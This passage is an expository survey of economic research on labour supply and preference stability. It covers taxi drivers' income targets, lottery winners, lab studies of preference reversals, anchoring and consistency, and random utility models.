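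A target based on expectations should matter only when earnings are a surprise, and the date and time predicted all but about an eighth of the variation in average hourly earnings. The surprises were small, which makes the data a good test, because Omar sticks to his target only when pay is fairly close to what he expected. Farber calculates that on about 98% of days, pay was close enough to expectations for even a weak target to produce an elasticity of −1. His formulas imply a narrower range, from about 6% below the expected wage to 8% above, but by his figures roughly nine days in ten still fell within it. On the half of days with the smallest surprises, the elasticity was 0.38.

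Some drivers may have targets even if most don't. Farber estimated separate elasticities for about 2,500 drivers with many shifts. About a quarter of the day drivers and a ninth of the night drivers had negative elasticities, but hardly any had one below −0.5. Some of the negative estimates will be due to chance.

The elasticity for new drivers rose from about 0.3 in their second week to about 0.7 in their third year. Drivers who quit within a dozen shifts responded less to pay than those who stayed, but the elasticity also rose among those who stayed, so they seem to have learned with practice. Camerer and his colleagues had also found that experienced drivers behaved less like target earners.

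Farber found that taxi drivers earned no more per hour when it rained. Their cabs carried passengers for about 5% more of the time, but slow traffic cancelled out the gain. This contradicts the popular explanation that taxis are hard to find in the rain because drivers reach their daily earnings targets sooner and go home early. About 7% fewer cabs were on the road when it rained, probably because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

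### A target that catches up

*Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (Thakral and Tô, 2021) uses the 2013 records to test whether it matters when in the shift a driver earns the money. After eight and a half hours of work, a driver who had earned 10% more than usual that day was 3% more likely to stop. If all of the extra money had come in the last hour, he was 10% more likely to stop. Extra money from the first four hours made little or no difference.

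The effect of recent earnings is difficult to explain in the standard model, because a good hour usually means that the next one will be good too. Thakral and Tô explain it with an earnings target that adjusts during the day. They estimate that the target adjusts to about 40% of a surprise within an hour and about 90% within four hours. Suppose Omar earns an unexpected $50. An hour later, his target has risen by about $20, so he is still $30 ahead of it. After four hours, it has risen by about $45, so he is only $5 ahead and has less reason to go home than he did after one hour.

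On this account, both sides were partly right, because drivers respond to most of the day's earnings as the standard model predicts but overreact to the most recent surprise. If this account is right, giving workers cash in the morning and seeing whether they go home early is a weak test for targets, because by the afternoon their targets may have risen to include the cash.

Two shifts with the same hours and earnings can therefore end differently, depending on when the money came in. Omar's preferences would look unstable to an analyst who recorded only the totals, but a utility function that includes recent surprises could describe both choices.

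Studies of other workers also disagree. Thakral and Tô list negative elasticities among swordfish fishermen in Hawaii and pear packers in California, and positive ones among lobster fishermen in Florida and taxi drivers in Stockholm. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* supports income targets. When a passenger in Singapore books a taxi and doesn't turn up, the driver loses money for a reason that has little to do with how busy the day is. No-shows are therefore better evidence than a simple comparison of good and bad days, because they avoid the problem of the ice storm.

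### Winning the lottery

A lottery prize can change a person's wealth far more than a good day's earnings change a driver's. If most people wanted only a modest amount of money, we would expect big winners to stop working.

David Cesarini and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, compared Swedish lottery players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Winners' yearly earnings fell by roughly 1% of the prize, mainly because they worked shorter hours. The fall came quickly, lasted for years, and was similar across sexes, ages and levels of education. They estimated that an extra dollar of unearned income reduces lifetime earnings by 17 cents for a winner aged 20 and 4 cents for one aged 60, who has fewer working years left.

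Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found a larger effect in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income*. Using tax records of American lottery winners, they estimated that an extra dollar of unearned income reduces a household's earnings by about 50 cents. Higher-income households reduced their earnings more. The two teams converted prizes into income differently, so the gap between the countries may be smaller than it looks.

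A simple utility function can produce the American figure. Suppose Ruth has 100 hours a week to divide between work and leisure, earns $20 an hour, and has the utility function

U = log(money spent) + log(hours of leisure).

If she worked all her available hours, she would have $2,000. With this function, she spends half of that on goods and keeps the other half as leisure, so she works 50 hours and spends $1,000. If a lottery prize then pays her $100 a week, she could have up to $2,100, so she spends $1,050. She needs to earn only $950 of it, so she works 47.5 hours. The extra $100 lowers her earnings by $50, even though she would still like more money. A function of money and leisure could also produce the smaller Swedish response, but it would need a different shape.

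Permanent pay rises have a similar effect. Farber cites a study of New York taxi drivers by Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues, which estimated an elasticity of −0.2 after fares rose in 1996 and 2004. A driver who expects better pay for years is noticeably richer, so he may take more time off even without a daily target.

People who play the lottery may want money more than people who don't, so these studies could underestimate how many people already have enough. But most winners kept working, so few of them had been working only to earn a sum that their prize would have covered.

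### Taking a job that pays less

People can also give up money by taking a lower-paid job they like better. It is hard to tell how often they do, because someone who moves to a lower-paying firm may have lost the old job or may never have heard of a better one.

In *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference* (2018), Isaac Sorkin inferred how attractive American firms were from the moves workers made between them. His method, which resembles the one search engines use to rank web pages, ranks a firm highly if it attracts workers from other highly ranked firms and loses few of its own. Suppose a hospital pays 10% less than a warehouse, but three workers move from the warehouse to the hospital for every one who moves the other way. If layoffs and recruiting can't account for this imbalance, the hospital must offer something these workers value at more than 10% of their warehouse pay, such as safer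 work or better hours.

After adjusting for layoffs and for how hard each firm was recruiting, Sorkin estimated that more than half of the variation in pay between firms makes up for differences in how pleasant the jobs are. Many workers therefore give up substantial pay for other features of a job. The estimate describes how workers choose in general, so it can't show what a particular worker would accept, and it depends on the adjustments being right.

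A utility function of only money and leisure could not explain these choices if the two jobs had the same hours. An analyst could add safety or the quality of the boss to the function, as Sorkin in effect did by letting each firm have a value apart from its pay. These workers still want money, because they would return to the warehouse for a large enough pay rise.

### How much money an ideal life needs

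Work records mostly describe people who are short of money by their own standards. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want if they could have it. Participants imagined their absolutely ideal life, then chose one of eight hypothetical lotteries. The prizes rose tenfold at each step from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough at the time to make the winner the richest person in the world.

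In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in some countries most chose $1 million or less. Reynolds (2022) reports in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* that few people chose the smallest prizes or $1 billion, but many chose the maximum. The share choosing the maximum ranged from 8% in China to 39% in Indonesia, and was 32% in the United States. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain puts the overall share at under a quarter.

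People in richer countries were no more or less likely to choose the maximum. Those who chose it tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries that put the group before the individual and accept differences in power, although Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* notes that China was an exception. They were also more likely than others to say they would spend the money on social problems, but most said they would spend it on themselves.

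Participants lost nothing by choosing a smaller prize, so their answers are fairly direct evidence that many people think they could have enough money. The answers are weaker evidence that these people would have no use for more. Many people gave away money in the dictator games, and someone who won $100 billion could likewise keep $10 million and give away the rest. The question was about participants' own ideal lives, so they may not have thought of this. Others may have disliked the idea of being the richest person in the world, because of the attention or because they think nobody should be that rich.

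The sums are also very large compared with most people's earnings. Someone who earns $60,000 a year for 40 years earns $2.4 million in total. Even if this person would stop wanting more money at $10 million, an economist who assumed that they always want more would almost never make a wrong prediction as a result.

### Whether wants grow with income

Some economists replied that people who set a limit now might raise it when they got richer. According to Bain, they cited work by Richard Easterlin, whose *Income and Happiness* (2001) argues that people's material aspirations grow with their incomes. Easterlin used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 that listed ten goods, including a second car, travel and a holiday home, and asked people which they had and which they wanted. As incomes rose, people still wanted about two more of the goods than they had.

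Bain and Bongiorno (2024) thought Easterlin had relied on selected subsets of the data, so in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* they reanalysed the answers of all 11,865 people in these surveys. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average. Bain adds that only about half of the participants said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average, and that this share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s.

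People with no unfulfilled wants among the ten listed goods may still want something else. Bain says that reviewers made this objection to his reanalysis but had not made it to Easterlin's original work. The questions about wealth partly answer the objection, since money can buy things that aren't on the list. The reanalysis gives some evidence that some people have few unmet wants, but it compares richer people with poorer people, so it doesn't show whether the same person's wants grow over the years, which was Easterlin's main claim.

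If Easterlin is right, people may never have enough. The economists' reply then answers the objection that people do not want money, but it also supports the objection that their preferences are unstable. Someone who expects to be content with a second car, buys one, and then wants a third has changed what they want, so a fixed utility function would misjudge the second car's long-run value to them.

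Bain calls the textbook claim of unlimited wants a lie, partly because an economics journal editor told him that "the number of economists seriously believing in literal non-satiation is very, very small". The editor may have meant only that the assumption is a convenient approximation, as it is in tests of people's purchases. But students who read in a textbook that everybody always wants more would not know it is an approximation.

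### Income and well-being

In a 2003 paper, Easterlin objects to economists inferring from people's choices that more money makes them better off, because he thinks higher incomes do not make people happier for long.

Other researchers have looked for an income beyond which reported well-being stops rising. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective well-being and income*, found no such point, whether they compared countries or people within a country. Reported well-being rose roughly with the logarithm of income, as utility does on Bernoulli's curve.

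In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' evaluations of their lives kept rising with income, but that their day-to-day emotions stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had used a phone app to ask people at random moments how they felt, found no such limit. Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked on the disagreement with Barbara Mellers as mediator, and in 2023 they reported that happiness levelled off at about $100,000 only for the unhappiest fifth or so of people, and kept rising for everyone else. The 2010 study's questions detected misery well but didn't reliably distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. In 2024 Killingsworth reported that people with fortunes of several million dollars were, on average, more satisfied with life than people earning over $500,000 a year.

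These comparisons can't show that the money made people happier, because cheerful people may earn more. Lotteries again give better evidence. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found that Swedes who won large prizes remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, though the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. This counts against the idea that people always get used to more money, at least when they judge their lives as a whole.

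Even so, a person who would be better off with more money may not seek it. Ruth might enjoy what a promotion would let her buy but turn the promotion down because she would see less of her daughter.

### Comparing what people do with what they say

Suppose Ruth tells a researcher that $10 million would be enough for her ideal life, and a colleague picks $100 billion. An analyst could use Bernoulli's curve for both of them but make Ruth's flat above $10 million. As long as neither could end up with more than $10 million, the two curves predict the same choices about overtime, so the warehouse's records could not show which of them had limited wants.

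Unlike a survey question about an ideal life, work records show what people give up for money when time is short and jobs differ. A utility function of money and leisure can describe Ruth's refusal of a Saturday shift, the shorter hours of lottery winners, and a limit at $10 million. The analyst has to add an income target to describe a driver who stops on reaching it, and features of the job to describe a nurse who prefers the hospital to a better-paid warehouse job with the same hours.

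## Experiments and panel studies: how stable preferences are

Work records seldom show the same person making the same choice twice, because pay, hours and family plans change from week to week. Experimenters can repeat a choice exactly, ask about the same options in another way, or ask the same question again a year later.

In two separate experiments published in 1989, one by Colin Camerer and the other by Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, people made some choices between gambles twice in the same experiment. Between a quarter and a third of their answers changed. Fairly rare slips could produce this. If someone has a favourite in each pair but picks the other gamble at random 16% of the time, their two answers will differ about 27% of the time (2 × 0.16 × 0.84). Experimenters tend to use gambles that are close in value, and people probably change their answers less often when one option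 is clearly better.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people rank two bets one way when choosing between them and the other way when pricing them, which is called a preference reversal. As Loomes and Pogrebna explain in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, one of the bets, the "$-bet", offers a fairly large prize with a chance well below half. The other, the "P-bet", offers a smaller prize with a much higher chance. One such pair was:

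- P-bet: 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and 1 of losing $1.
- $-bet: 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, and 25 of losing $1.50.

The P-bet and the $-bet are each worth about $3.85 on average. Suppose Ruth chooses the P-bet, but when asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, she says $3.75 for the P-bet and $5.50 for the $-bet. If she means both prices and wants money, her preferences are circular. She prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, likes the $-bet as much as $5.50, prefers $5.50 to $3.75, and likes $3.75 as much as the P-bet.

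Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Economists were still doubtful. Grether and Plott's *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". It listed possible flaws in the earlier studies, including that they lacked real payments and that the experimenters were psychologists, whom subjects might suspect of deceiving them.

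Grether and Plott paid some subjects according to their decisions. To encourage honest prices, they used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. The subject names a minimum selling price for a bet, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least the minimum, the subject sells the bet for that amount. Otherwise, the subject plays the bet. Naming too high a price can't raise the offer, so it can only make the subject miss a sale they wanted.

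Payment did not remove the reversals. When unpaid subjects chose the P-bet, they put a higher price on the $-bet 56% of the time. Paid subjects did so 70% of the time (69 of 99 cases). The opposite reversal was much rarer. When paid subjects chose the $-bet, they priced the P-bet higher in only 22 of 174 cases.

Random slips can't explain this imbalance. If people slipped equally often when choosing and when pricing, the two kinds of reversal would be about equally common. If they slipped more often when pricing, most reversals would come from people who chose the more popular bet, the $-bet, and then priced the P-bet higher. But in three quarters of the reversals, people chose the P-bet and priced the $-bet higher.

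Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced the source of the reversals in 1990 by adding a sum of money to the comparison. In Ruth's case, they might have asked whether she preferred $4.50 to each bet. If she prefers $4.50 to the $-bet, her price of $5.50 was too high. If she prefers the $-bet to $4.50, and $4.50 to the P-bet, her choices are circular. They attributed about two thirds of reversals to overpricing of the $-bet alone and about a tenth to circular preferences. Someone naming a price in dollars may start from the $16 prize and not come down far enough. Ruth's ranking of the two bets could therefore be steady even though her prices don't reflect it.

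Practice reduces preference reversals in some settings. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996), people priced bets repeatedly, either in an auction against others or alone under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. The two methods gave similar results in the first round but different ones by the fifth, and the auctions reduced the number of reversals. Bidders may have learned what the bets were worth to them or moved towards the prices others were paying. Collins and James (2015) conclude that how people are asked to respond and randomness in their choices together explain reversals.

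### Arbitrary anchors

The price people are willing to pay can also depend on a number unrelated to the product. In a study published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay that much for each product, and then stated the most they would pay. The 20% of students with the highest digits would pay an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with about $16 for the 20% with the lowest.

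The students still agreed about which products were better. Almost all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. Their rankings alone would suggest sensible preferences, but the amounts they were willing to pay were a poor measure of what the products were worth to them. Ariely and his co-authors called this combination "coherent arbitrariness".

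Later studies found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that random anchors had little effect on prices for everyday goods. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the 2003 experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Oscar Bergman and colleagues found that Swedish students did respond to anchors, but that those who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability responded less. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate average effect, smaller than the original. So irrelevant numbers can change the prices people name, but the threefold difference for the keyboard isn't typical.

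The other options available can matter too. *Rational inference of relative preferences*, a paper on a mathematical model of choice, cites studies in which changing the set of options systematically changed people's preferences. It proposes that people judge how desirable an option is by comparing it with the others available.

### Choices that run in a circle

In 1969 Tversky tried to produce circular preferences, which no utility function can represent, with five gambles:

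| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Subjects saw each gamble's chance of winning as the shaded part of a circle, so the chances looked about equal for neighbouring gambles. Someone who ignores such small differences will choose the larger prize, and so prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. But the difference in chances between A and E is easy to see, and the same person may choose E because it is more likely to win.

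Tversky screened 18 students and studied the eight who seemed most likely to have circular preferences. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Several usually chose the larger prize in neighbouring pairs, but usually chose E, the gamble with the smallest prize, over A, the one with the largest. Tversky took this as evidence of circular preferences, but Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight.

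Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that what people usually choose is the wrong test of whether their preferences are circular. Suppose Ruth's mood changes from day to day, and she ranks three shifts in one of these orders, each a third of the time: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. She chooses A over B on two days in three, and B over C and C over A just as often. Her usual choices form a circle, even though she has a consistent ranking every day.

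A stricter test is to add up the three frequencies. Someone whose ranking is not circular can hold at most two of these three preferences at once: A over B, B over C, and C over A. The frequencies therefore can't total more than 200%. Ruth's total exactly 200%. If each had been 80%, they would total 240%, and no mixture of non-circular rankings could produce them. Regenwetter and his colleagues applied such tests to Tversky's data and to a new experiment with 18 people. Shifting but non-circular rankings could account for nearly all the choices.

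This suggests that circular preferences are rare, but not that preferences are stable. The mixture model fits because it lets a person's ranking change from one choice to the next. The data can't show whether the ranking changed or the person had one ranking and sometimes failed to follow it.

### Consistency across many choices

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured the efficiency index of 1,182 adults from a Dutch survey panel designed to represent the population. The index is 1 when someone's choices fully satisfy GARP. Each person made 25 decisions online, each time dividing points between two accounts along a line on a graph. The exchange rate between the accounts varied between decisions. After each division, the computer picked one account at random and counted only the points in it.

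The average index was 0.881. In an earlier laboratory experiment at Berkeley, 93 students and staff who faced 50 such decisions averaged 0.954. Random choosers in Fisman and colleagues' simulation averaged 0.60, also over 50 decisions. Most of the Dutch adults were much more consistent than random choosers but less consistent than the Berkeley participants.

Differences between groups were small. The average index was 3.3 percentage points lower for people with low incomes than for those with high incomes, and 2.6 points lower for the less educated. It was 5.1 points lower for older people than for younger people, and 2.4 points lower for women than for men. Caution about risk was almost unrelated to consistency.

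Among 517 households, one standard deviation more consistency in the person managing the finances was associated with 15–19% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. This suggests that some inconsistency reflects mistakes that also cost people money outside the experiment, since a change of taste alone need not make anyone poorer. But the study was observational, and money worries might also make people less attentive and therefore less consistent.

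A person can also score high on the index and still choose badly. Someone who always put every point in the first account would score 1, even though, when the line ran from 50 points in the first account to 100 in the second, they would have taken an even chance of 50 points over an even chance of 100. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each person's decisions with the accounts swapped and recalculated the index. The average fell to 0.733.

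They point out that miscalculations, misclicks and ill-suited rules of thumb can cause GARP violations, as can changes in preferences during the experiment.

Shopping records cover longer periods. Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum studied the grocery purchases of about 500 American households over two years. Most households violated GARP, but someone exploiting their inconsistencies through trade could have extracted only about 6% of the money involved. Some apparent inconsistencies may come from guests, storage or seasonal needs that the records omit.

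### The same person months later

Researchers often measure stability over time with the correlation between people's scores in two sessions. The correlation is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position, and around 0 if the first score does not help predict the second.

Measures of patience are fairly stable over time. In 2009 Kris Kirby reported on students who chose between smaller sums now and larger sums later. The correlation between their first and later measurements was 0.77 after five weeks and 0.63 after 57 weeks, although only 46 of the original 100 students were left by then. A 2024 meta-analysis of 30 publications by Brett Gelino and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.67, and correlations were higher when researchers retested people within a month.

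Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger ran paid experiments measuring patience with about 1,400 people in Boston over two years. The group's average patience hardly changed. Some individuals' answers changed, but the changes were unrelated to changes in their income or family. This is consistent with most of the changes being noise, although other events in people's lives could also have caused them.

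Measured attitudes to risk, and how stable they appear, depend heavily on the method used. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues gave people a questionnaire and a series of gambles, then repeated both about a year later. The questionnaire results had a correlation of 0.78 between the two sessions, but choices in the gambles showed virtually no stability. The two measures were also unrelated to each other. Stefan Zeisberger, Dennis Vrecko and Thomas Langer fitted a model of risky choice to the decisions of 86 people twice, a month apart. The average estimates were very stable, but those for a third of the individuals changed significantly.

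The largest synthesis so far is a 2025 meta-analysis by Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues, covering 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. People's descriptions of themselves and their reports of how often they took risks were more stable than their choices in experimental tasks. Stability also varied with age and with the kind of risk. Different measures agreed poorly, so Bagaïni and colleagues questioned whether they measure the same thing.

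A questionnaire score can stay stable while the underlying preference changes. A respondent may call herself cautious every year because she remembers thinking of herself that way, even if she has started taking more risks. It is harder to stay consistent in this way when choosing between gambles, but answers to a few gambles also vary more by chance.

### After a depression or an earthquake

Large events could change preferences more than an ordinary year does. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel studied American household surveys from 1960 to 2007. People who had lived through periods of poor stock returns, such as the Great Depression, were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own stocks. Recent returns affected these choices more than distant ones, but the effects lasted for decades.

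These people also expected lower returns in future. Someone who avoids stocks because they expect prices to fall may be as willing to take risks as before. The surveys also asked about willingness to take risks, and the answers are some evidence that more than beliefs had changed, but people may have been thinking of current market conditions when they answered.

Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales asked an Italian bank's customers about a hypothetical gamble with stated odds in 2007 and again in 2009. The customers became much more cautious after the financial crisis, including those who had not lost money. Students who watched a scene from a horror film also became more cautious, so fear could explain the change. A fearful person's preferences may return to normal once the fear passes.

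Studies disagree about whether disasters make people more or less willing to take risks. Lisa Cameron and Manisha Shah found that Indonesians who had recently experienced a flood or an earthquake took fewer risks in paid gambles and thought another disaster more likely. Chie Hanaoka, Hitoshi Shigeoka and Yasutora Watanabe surveyed the same people before and after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, and found that men in the places it shook hardest became more tolerant of risk. The difference was still there five years later. Because the Japanese study measured people beforehand, its result is less likely to reflect cautious and bold people having lived in different places all along.

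Andreas Drichoutis and Rodolfo Nayga compared groups of students in Athens tested before and during the COVID-19 pandemic and found no change in attitudes to risk or delay. Shocks can change people's choices for years, but an analyst can't predict from a shock's size alone whether preferences will change or in which direction.

### Different wants or wrong answers

People can give unstable answers even when their preferences are stable. Ruth might know exactly how much she likes money and still struggle to work out what a gamble is worth to her. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate preferences from this difficulty by removing the risk from gambles while keeping them just as hard to value.

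Subjects saw 100 boxes. For example, 90 might contain $25 and 10 nothing. In the lottery version, a computer would open one box at random and pay what was inside. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, subjects received the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain in this example. They valued each version by choosing between it and a rising list of dollar amounts. Anyone who wants money should value this mirror at $22.50, whatever they think of risk.

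In the lotteries, subjects overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones. The pattern was reversed for losses, so they treated a 10% chance of losing $25 as worse than a certain loss of $2.50. This combination, called the fourfold pattern, was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, even though the mirrors involve no probabilities and economists usually attribute the pattern to the way people weigh probabilities. Apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong in mirrors where subjects could not lose money.

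People who made larger errors with mirrors also valued lotteries further from their average payouts (a correlation of 0.68). Those who gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions showed the pattern more strongly. Oprea concludes that much of what economists take for attitudes to risk comes from mistakes people make when something is hard to value. If he is right, a person who refuses a favourable small bet may dislike losses less than loss aversion suggests.

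In 2025 Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu argued that Oprea's subjects had been confused. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 75% of them made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median subject valued mirrors correctly but still showed the usual pattern with lotteries. At least once, 21% of all subjects valued a worse prospect above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

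Careless answers can imitate the fourfold pattern. Suppose someone answers correctly four times in five and otherwise picks at random from a list running from $0 to $25, which gives an average of $12.50. Their average value for a mirror worth $2.50 is then $4.50 (0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50), and for one worth $22.50 it is $20.50. The random answers alone make them appear to overvalue the small amount and undervalue the large one. The same carelessness with lotteries would produce the same pattern, so their answers for mirrors and lotteries would correlate. Wu (2025) makes this point about the correlation in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*.

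In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the comprehension questions were meant to train subjects, who made far fewer errors as they went along. Even among subjects who made no errors on these questions, average values for mirrors departed from the right answer in the usual direction, and about three quarters of individual valuation errors went that way. He thinks the median hides this. But random answers distort averages most, so this evidence doesn't rule out carelessness. It does show that even some of the best-trained subjects valued the mirrors incorrectly.

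Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, disputes Oprea's conclusion, not the data. He points out that Kahneman and Tversky, who built prospect theory around these patterns, derived them from general principles of perception and never claimed the patterns were rational. Finding them in riskless choices therefore supports the theory. Part of the dispute is over the word "preference", which Oprea uses for what would be good for the person and most economists use for whatever the person's choices reveal.

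A much larger study suggests that confusion strongly affects how people choose in riskless tasks. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) used 74,000 decisions from more than 4,000 people to examine caution about small gambles and a pattern like the one in Allais's experiments. At first, both seemed to appear in riskless versions too, but they mostly faded there when the researchers emphasised that a task involved no risk, or looked only at people who had understood it. Both patterns remained strong in real gambles, which weakens the case for treating them as mistakes. However, the study didn't test the fourfold pattern, which is Oprea's main result.

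Bernheim and colleagues also asked people why they weren't fully confident in their choices. For half of the risky choices, a main reason was that the chosen option was risky. People gave a main reason implying that they might have chosen badly for only 22% of risky choices, compared with 52% of riskless ones. So someone who says "I'm not sure" about a gamble may know what they want but not whether they will win.

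### How much is noise

These numbers give only a rough estimate of how stable preferences are, and stability depends on what changes between measurements. When the only difference is that a few minutes have passed, people change a quarter to a third of their choices between similar gambles. Choices of this kind are noisy enough that a single answer is unreliable.

Changing the question can add about as much inconsistency as noise does. In Grether and Plott's paid group, 91 of 273 choices disagreed with the prices people had given the bets. If the 22 reversals in the less common direction were all noise, and noise caused equally many in the other direction, it would account for 44 of the 91. The remaining 47, about half, would come from switching between choosing and pricing. This probably understates the noise a little, because overpricing the $-bet would have hidden some of the less common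 reversals. The psychologists had also designed the bets to produce reversals, so the share due to switching would be smaller for most pairs of bets. But the method also affects valuations of other bets. When Oprea replaced his list of dollar amounts with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, people's valuations changed about four times as much as when he removed the risk.

Lasting change is harder to find over a single year. If Kirby's sessions were equally noisy, a correlation of 0.77 means that 77% of the variation in students' scores lasted five weeks. The other 23% was noise or short-lived change. By 57 weeks the shared part had fallen to 63%, so lasting change might account for another 14%. With so few students, the true figure could be zero or twice as high. For gambles, the noise is often so large that a low correlation is weak evidence of how much anyone's preferences changed.

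A correlation can also miss lasting change. If a recession made everyone more cautious by the same amount, people would keep their positions relative to each other, and the correlation would stay at 1. Studies of shocks can detect such a shift, but most can't fully separate new preferences from new beliefs or a temporary mood.

Suppose Ruth turns down a gamble in January and accepts it a year later. She may have made a mistake one of those times, changed her attitude to risk, or read the second question differently. Asking her twice on each occasion would show how often she makes mistakes, and asking in two formats would show how much the wording matters. Researchers would also need to ask what she thought her chances were, because a change in that belief could also explain her different choice.

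## Theory: models that let utility vary, and what they give up

Ruth may answer the same shift offer differently from week to week because of a mistake, her mood, the supervisor's wording or a lasting change in her tastes. An economist can still describe her choices with a utility function by letting part of it vary and holding the rest fixed, as each model below does.

### Fixed utility plus noise

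Random utility models give each option a fixed utility, v, and add a random amount to it each time a person chooses. The person takes whichever option has the highest total. The random amount may stand for the person's mood, a mistake, or something they care about that the analyst can't see.

Analysts often assume a particular distribution for the random amounts because it leads to a simple formula, the logit choice rule. One way to derive the rule is to imagine that each option has an alarm that rings at a random moment, and that an alarm's chance of ringing in the next second stays the same however long it has been silent. If the shift's alarm rings at an average rate of r<sub>1</sub> and the free Saturday's at r<sub>2</sub>, the shift's alarm rings first with probability r<sub>1</sub>/(r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub>).

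Now set each option's rate to e<sup>v/s</sup>, where s is a positive number called the scale. The wait for that option's alarm is e<sup>−v/s</sup> × T, where T is the wait for an alarm with a rate of 1. Taking the logarithm of the wait and multiplying by −s gives v − s log T. This is the option's fixed utility plus a random amount, −s log T, which has the same distribution for every option. The shortest wait gives the highest total, so Ruth chooses the option whose alarm rings first. She accepts the shift with probability

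e<sup>v(shift)/s</sup> / (e<sup>v(shift)/s</sup> + e<sup>v(free)/s</sup>) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(v(shift) − v(free))/s</sup>).

If the shift's utility is 1 higher and the scale is 1, the probability is 1/(1 + e<sup>−1</sup>), or about 0.73. A difference of 2 at a scale of 2 gives the same probability. An analyst therefore can't tell from these choices whether Ruth has mild preferences and rarely makes mistakes, or has strong preferences and often makes them.

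Suppose Ruth accepts $180 in 73% of weeks and $130 in half of them, and every extra dollar adds the same utility. Her free Saturday is then worth about $130 to her. Raising the offer from $180 to $230 would raise the difference in utility from 1 to 2, so the rule predicts that she will accept $230 in 88% of weeks. If she accepted it in only 75%, the analyst would have to change the model.

Random utility models also imply that adding offers to a list can't make Ruth more likely to choose one that was already on it. If she prefers the Saturday shift to everything else on the longer list, she would also have preferred it to everything else on the shorter one.

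The logit rule is stricter, because it implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Suppose Ruth is equally likely to work or stay at home, and the supervisor then lets her choose between two identical shifts at different loading doors. The rule gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so it predicts that she will now work two Saturdays in three. Few people would work more often just because they could choose a door. An analyst can avoid this prediction by letting the random amounts for the two shifts rise and fall together, but must then estimate more numbers.

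Even a complete record of a person's choices may not show how their rankings vary. Suppose Ruth always prefers hot drinks to cold ones, but prefers tea to coffee on only half of all days and cola to water on only half of all days. Nobody could tell from her purchases whether she prefers cola on the same days that she prefers tea, because she buys a cold drink only when she can't have a hot one.

### Fixed tastes in changing circumstances

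Stigler and Becker kept tastes fixed and explained changes in behavior by changes in people's circumstances. On their account, people want concerts for the enjoyment of music, which they produce from concerts, time and past listening. Someone who has heard a lot of music gets more enjoyment from an hour of it, and so listens more, although they value enjoyment exactly as much as before.

Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, uses this theory to illustrate how stable preferences can explain any behaviour if the utility function is complicated enough. An analyst can explain why a person buys ice cream in July and winter boots in January, without assuming a change in tastes, by adding the season to the utility function. But the analyst can also add something unobservable, such as accumulated experience, and say that it must have changed whenever the person's behaviour did. Economists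 had defended stable preferences by raising the same objection to theories of changing tastes.

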